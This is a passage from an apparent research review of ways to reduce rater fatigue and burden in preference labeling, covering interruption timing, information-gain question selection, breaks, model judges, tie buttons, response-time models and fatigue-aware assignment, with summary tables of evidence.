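If an audit shows that burden is changing the labels, a developer can ask easier or fewer questions, ask at better moments, or give raters a rest. Researchers have tried all of these, but they mostly measured how people felt or how well the system learned, and few checked whether the answers improved.

### Asking at a better moment

At Microsoft, Kapoor and Horvitz (2008), in *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models*, compared four ways of deciding when to interrupt office workers. Their program, BusyBody, used typing, open windows, calendar entries and nearby conversation to predict whether someone was too busy to be interrupted. To learn this, it had to interrupt people with a pop-up that asked whether they were busy. The researchers randomly assigned employees to one of four versions and analyzed two weeks of data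 from 37 people:

- The random version asked at random times, four times an hour by default.
- The uncertainty version asked whenever it put the chance that the person was busy between 25% and 75%.
- The cost-aware version asked only if the expected improvement in its predictions was worth the interruption, which the researchers priced at $2 for a busy person and $1 for anyone else.
- The selective-memory version did the same, but could also set aside old answers that no longer fitted the situation and bring them back later.

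| Version | Prompts per day | Answered "busy" | Annoyance (1 to 10) | Accuracy after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.4 | 73% | 7.4 | 65.8% |
| Uncertainty | 19.7 | 64% | 6.4 | 62.8% |
| Cost-aware | 16.2 | 63% | 6.2 | 71.0% |
| Selective memory | 4.7 | 47% | 4.9 | 69.8% |

Only the selective-memory version asked significantly fewer questions than the others, and it asked nearly all of them in the first week. People found it less annoying than the other three versions combined, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). The true benefit may be larger, because every version also showed two random prompts an hour to test its predictions, and people couldn't tell these from the rest. Over an eight-hour day, that would add 16 prompts to the selective-memory version's five.

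People in the random group answered "busy" 73% of the time, so a program that always predicted "busy" would probably have beaten BusyBody's 66% accuracy for them. Kapoor and Horvitz also had no way to check the answers, and someone who wants a pop-up to go away may click either button.

Asking less often when people are busy gives the program fewer examples of busy moments to learn from. Similarly, a chatbot developer who requested feedback only during relaxed conversations would learn little about urgent ones. A few prompts at random times, like those used to test BusyBody, would at least let the developer measure how well the system does in both.

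A robot can also try to check whether someone is free before asking. Banerjee, Silva and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior*, had 42 people build structures from wooden pieces, with breaks in between, while a robot repeatedly came in to ask for help with its own structures. People could ignore the robot, which left after two minutes. In one group, the robot approached after a random wait. In another, it used a model that estimated from the person's gaze, posture and surroundings whether they were free. In the third, a human operator watched the robot's camera feed and chose when it should approach.

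| Result | Random | Model | Human operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions that came during building | 41% | 32% | 4% |
| Requests ignored per person (median) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Delay before helping, if the person was building when the robot arrived (median) | 48 s | 21 s | 12 s |
| Rating of the robot's timing and consideration, out of 10 (median) | 4 | 7 | 9 |

People thought the robot with the model was more considerate than the random one, but only the robot with a human operator was ignored significantly less often than the random one. The two people who took turns operating it didn't fully agree on when to interrupt. One never interrupted anyone who was building, while the other sometimes sent the robot in as a person was finishing.

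Participants completed about the same number of tasks in all three groups, so better timing got the robot more answers but didn't make people more productive. In a product, fewer ignored requests could mean less selective nonresponse. But Banerjee and colleagues don't report whether people built the robot's structures correctly, so the extra answers may have been no better than the others. Better timing also may not reduce people's workload much. In the tidying experiment, Hu and colleagues found about the same overall workload whether the robot asked during the task or afterward.

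### Choosing questions people can answer

A program may be unable to predict an answer because it doesn't know what the person wants, or because the person sees no difference between the options. The answer is useful only in the first case. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to move its arm, starting with a range of 0 to 10 meters per second. A correct answer to whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would rule out half the range, but nobody could tell the two movements apart.

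Their remedy is to choose the question with the highest *information gain*:

information gain = H(q | Q) − average over ω of H(q | ω, Q)

Here Q is the pair of options, q is the answer, and ω is one set of preferences the person might have. H measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 for a certain answer to 1 for a coin flip. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's preferences.

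Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the person preferring A or B, by the same margin in either case. Its own uncertainty is 1 bit whatever the margin, but the value of asking depends on how large the margin is.

| Margin between A and B | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points (identical options) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 point | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 3 points | 0.28 | 0.72 |
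| 6 points | 0.02 | 0.98 |

An older method, *volume removal*, selects questions to rule out as many possible preferences as it can. Bıyık and colleagues prove that it gives a pair of identical options the highest possible score. The method works in practice only because its search usually settles on another pair first.

Near-ties are still useful for measuring a small difference precisely once the program has a rough estimate of it. But early on, the program learns more by finding out which of two very different preferences a person has, and people can answer these questions easily.

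Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 people who watched simulations of a car and an object-tossing robot, and 12 who watched a real robot. In each experiment, people answered 30 questions, half from each method, in random order. They rated the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behavior the robot learned from those questions.

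The experiment is unusual in measuring both burden and the usefulness of the feedback. It can't show how much of the improvement came from more accurate answers, because a correct answer to one of these questions would also have taught the robot more. Simulated people gave fewer wrong answers with the new method, but their mistakes followed the formula the method assumes.

The same approach can determine when a robot should stop asking questions. The developer subtracts each question's burden from its information gain, and the robot stops once no question's gain exceeds its burden. The burden can include answering time or the number of similar questions the person has already seen. The proof that this is the best time to stop assumes that each question's burden is fixed. If rest makes questions less burdensome to a tired person, the robot should pause instead of stopping for good.

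Leaving out hard comparisons also leaves the reward model untested on them. Two medical answers might differ only in the dose they recommend. If the reward model hasn't learned that doses matter, it will give both about the same score and predict that a person is equally likely to choose either. The system will then skip the pair, although the model needs labels on pairs like this. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of what people can answer.

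A test set that also contained only easy pairs would hide the reward model's errors on hard ones. Suppose 70% of the pairs that matter are easy, and the model gets 90% of those right but only 60% of the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 81%, but the test would show 90%. A developer could therefore give raters mostly easy pairs for training and have rested experts judge a random sample that includes hard ones for testing.

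### Putting questions in a better order

Even easy questions can become tiring if each one is about something different. Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki argue in *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning* (2019) that standard active learning can slow teachers down or cause more errors because it ignores how one question follows another. Twenty-six people taught a small humanoid robot that used three strategies: asking what it was most uncertain about, ordering its questions to reduce the teacher's workload, or combining the two. The combination gave a good compromise between how well the robot learned and how demanding people found the teaching.

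In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, Hou (2025) had a robot request demonstrations in gradually more difficult situations. This reduced the time the 26 participants needed and the number of failed demonstrations. The drop in failures is direct evidence of better feedback. But people can build skill at controlling a robot by practicing on easy cases, and starting with easy cases may help less when they compare chatbot replies.

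Ordering questions from easy to hard also puts the hardest ones last, when people are most tired. This matters little in a short robot lesson, but in a full shift it might be better to put hard pairs after a brief warm-up or a break. A developer using either order would still need the randomly placed test pairs from the audit.

### Breaks and diversions

Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013), in *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, tested very short breaks on Mechanical Turk. They recruited 270 workers for three tasks, each with at least an hour of work available. Some workers occasionally got a game in which they could gamble part of their earnings at fair odds, some got a comic to read, and the rest got no breaks. The researchers kept pay equal across the groups. The table, calculated from the published coefficients, compares how much work people did with and without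 breaks.

| Task | Game | Comic |
|---|---|---|
| Rating Wikipedia articles | 3.0 times as much | 4.6 times as much |
| Deciding whether database entries match | 1.3 times (not significant) | 2.8 times as much |
| Identifying what an image shows | 0.5 times as much | 1.5 times (not significant) |

The game halved the work people did on the images, perhaps because playing it took more effort than the quick judgments it interrupted. Rzeszotarski and colleagues suggest that breaks help more when the task is complex and when the break resembles the work.

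Accuracy and speed were slightly better with breaks, but the differences were not statistically significant. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. The comparison may also understate the benefit of breaks, because people who had them often worked for longer. If accuracy normally falls with time, staying equally accurate over three times as much work would be a benefit. The paper doesn't report accuracy by amount of work, so we can't tell whether breaks helped in this way.

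*And Now for Something Completely Different* (Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues, 2015), a later paper by the same team, seems to have found much the same. According to a reader's notes on the paper, *Crowdsourcing Workflows With Microdiversions*, workers got a dice game or an installment of a story about every ten minutes and could skip either. More people kept working on some of the tasks, but accuracy didn't change.

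Keeping people at work longer benefits the customer, but it doesn't show that the workers felt less burdened. A comic that persuades a bored worker to continue could even produce more labels from tired people. Raters on a fixed shift can't leave early, so the main result hardly applies to them. A more relevant trial would give everyone the same amount of work and compare their accuracy on the same difficult pairs before and after a break.

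### Sending fewer comparisons to people

Developers can also have a language model judge some of the comparisons and send people only the rest. Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs and sends people the 2,000 the model is least certain about. People answer 80% fewer questions, but the remaining ones are all hard. If an average comparison takes 79 seconds and a hard one takes two minutes, their working time falls by 70%. Each hour of work is more demanding, though, which on Krosnick's account makes satisficing more likely.

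The judge can also be confident and wrong. If it is wrong on 5% of the other 8,000 pairs, the data set contains 400 wrong labels that no person has checked. These mistakes may well share a cause, such as a bias toward longer replies, in which case they won't average out. If people checked a random 400 of the 8,000 pairs, they would find about 20 mistakes, enough to estimate the error rate and perhaps identify a shared cause.

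In the AlpacaFarm experiment, human labels produced a better model than labels from a single GPT-4 judge. But GPT-4 is now an old model, and the experiment didn't test a mixture of human and machine labels.

A robot that feeds people faces a similar choice between asking for help and acting alone. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (2024) describes a way to predict how much each question would add to the person's workload. To collect data, the researchers had people do a distracting task online, for five and a half minutes at a time, while a simulated robot asked for help. Some questions were multiple choice, some asked people to draw a box around a piece of food, and others asked why the robot had failed to pick it up. People rated their workload after each question.

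A preference-labeling system could use such predictions to give the judge the pairs that would require the most effort from people for the least information, perhaps two long replies that differ only in tone. The workload ratings don't show whether people answered correctly, so the developer would still need to find out which pairs people judge well.

### Tie and skip buttons

An "about equal" button could let people report a tie in some cases where they would otherwise guess. Bıyık and colleagues model this by assuming that people may fail to notice small differences. In their model, with the settings they chose, someone comparing two equally good options calls them equal 46% of the time and picks each one 27% of the time. If one option is better by three points, people choose it 88% of the time, report a tie 10% of the time and pick the worse option 2% of the time. Without the button, they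 pick the worse option 5% of the time.

The button reduced wrong answers in the simulations, but the user studies did not include it. A burdened rater might press it to avoid reading the replies, but that would do less harm than clicking the left-hand reply without reading either. If a rater reports a tie without reading in 20% of their answers and the developer drops ties, the data set loses a fifth of that rater's labels but gains no false preferences.

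A skip button has the same advantage. Simulated robot teachers that could skip pairs did less damage than those that made random mistakes. People may use either button selectively, so the audit should cover both ties and skips and check whether they become more common later in the shift.

### Response time as a measure of preference

People often answer faster when they have a strong preference, so response time might contain information that the choice alone leaves out. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts comparisons into groups, such as all those made by one rater in one session, and ranks them by speed within each group. The reward model then learns to give the fastest answers the largest score differences. In the paper's example, answers that took 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds correspond to differences of 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5 points.

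In simulations, this method needed 61% to 83% as many labels as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to do equally well. The response times were also simulated, and the tests on language-model data used annotator agreement in place of response time.

One objection is that tired people also answer fast. The drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological account of quick decisions, helps show how much this matters. It assumes that a person gathers evidence until it reaches a boundary on A's side or B's side. The evidence moves toward the better option at an average speed v, which reflects the strength of the preference. The distance to the boundary, a, reflects how cautious the person is. The version in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) becomes the Bradley–Terry model if the developer ignores the response times.

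*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) highlights the ratio of average choice to average response time. If choosing A counts as 1 and choosing B as −1, this ratio equals v/a in the basic model. It measures the strength of preference as long as caution stays the same. The table shows what happens to the ratio when caution changes, with time in arbitrary units.

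| Rater | v | a | Chooses A | Average time | Choice divided by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.50 | 1.0 | 73% | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Tired and less cautious | 0.50 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Tired and slower to gather evidence | 0.25 | 1.0 | 62% | 0.98 | 0.25 |

The less cautious rater likes A exactly as much as the fresh one does. A developer who assumed constant caution would conclude from the ratio that the preference had doubled, while one who looked only at the choices would conclude that it had halved. Using response times this way could therefore make fatigue more harmful than it would be if the developer ignored them.

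A developer could avoid this by estimating caution separately for each hour. The share of people choosing A depends on v × a, and the ratio gives v/a, so together they determine v and a. The standard model doesn't make these separate estimates by itself. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) notes that it can't account for changes in caution or processing speed over repeated trials.

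Kaufmann and colleagues suggest comparing answers only within a session. This partly meets the objection, because a rater who hurries throughout a session hurries on every pair being compared. But if the rater gives two of ten answers without reading, those two will probably be the fastest, and the method would treat them as the strongest preferences. Short replies also take less time to read, whichever one the rater prefers. In the project on Setswana tweets, the students took about as long over tweets they agreed on as over tweets they didn't, so response time may not always be a useful sign of an easy choice.

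The idea is promising for alert raters, but on a long shift it should be used only after removing answers that came too fast for the rater to have read the material and checking the rest against repeated pairs.

### Matching queries to rested raters

A company with many raters could send each query to someone who isn't tired. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* tests a program that ranks annotators by mood, fatigue and past accuracy. The annotators are simulated, and their moods vary over the day depending on whether they are morning or evening types. Taking mood and fatigue into account reduced annotation errors on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits and predicting wine quality, but the trained model's accuracy improved less.

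In the simulation, tired annotators were less accurate by design, so a program that knew who was tired had an advantage. With real annotators, a company would have to infer mood and fatigue or ask about them, and asking adds another query. Annotators may also object to being monitored, or hide their tiredness if admitting it would mean getting less work. A company could get some of the benefit without monitoring by giving difficult pairs to people who have just started work or returned from a break.

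### Comparing the remedies

None of these trials addressed follow-up avoidance. The best-tested remedy for it is still to group the filter questions in a survey. The table includes this remedy alongside the others.

| Remedy | Effects it might reduce | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-aware prompting | Selective nonresponse, shortcuts | Moderate for less annoyance; answers unchecked | Fewer labels from busy moments |
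| Waiting until a person looks free | Selective nonresponse | Moderate with a human operator, weaker with a model; answer quality unreported | Delays and camera monitoring |
| Informative but easy pairs | Noisier choice | Moderate; small studies found easier questions and better learned behavior | Hard pairs go untested |
| Better question order | Noisier choice | Moderate for robot teaching | Slower learning, or hard questions when people are tired |
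| Grouped filter questions | Follow-up avoidance | Strong in surveys, untested in preference labeling | Less complete follow-up answers |
| Short breaks and diversions | Noisier choice, shortcuts, changed standard | Moderate for keeping workers; no clear gain in accuracy | Lost time; some breaks drive people away |
| Model judge for some pairs | Noisier choice, shortcuts | Weak; effect on raters' burden unknown | Shared machine errors and harder work for people |
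| Tie and skip buttons | Noisier choice, shortcuts | Weak; simulations only | Missing labels that may not be random |
| Response times | Noisier choice | Weak; simulated times | Can mistake haste for strong preference |
| Fatigue-aware assignment | Noisier choice, shortcuts | Weak; simulated annotators | Monitoring of raters |
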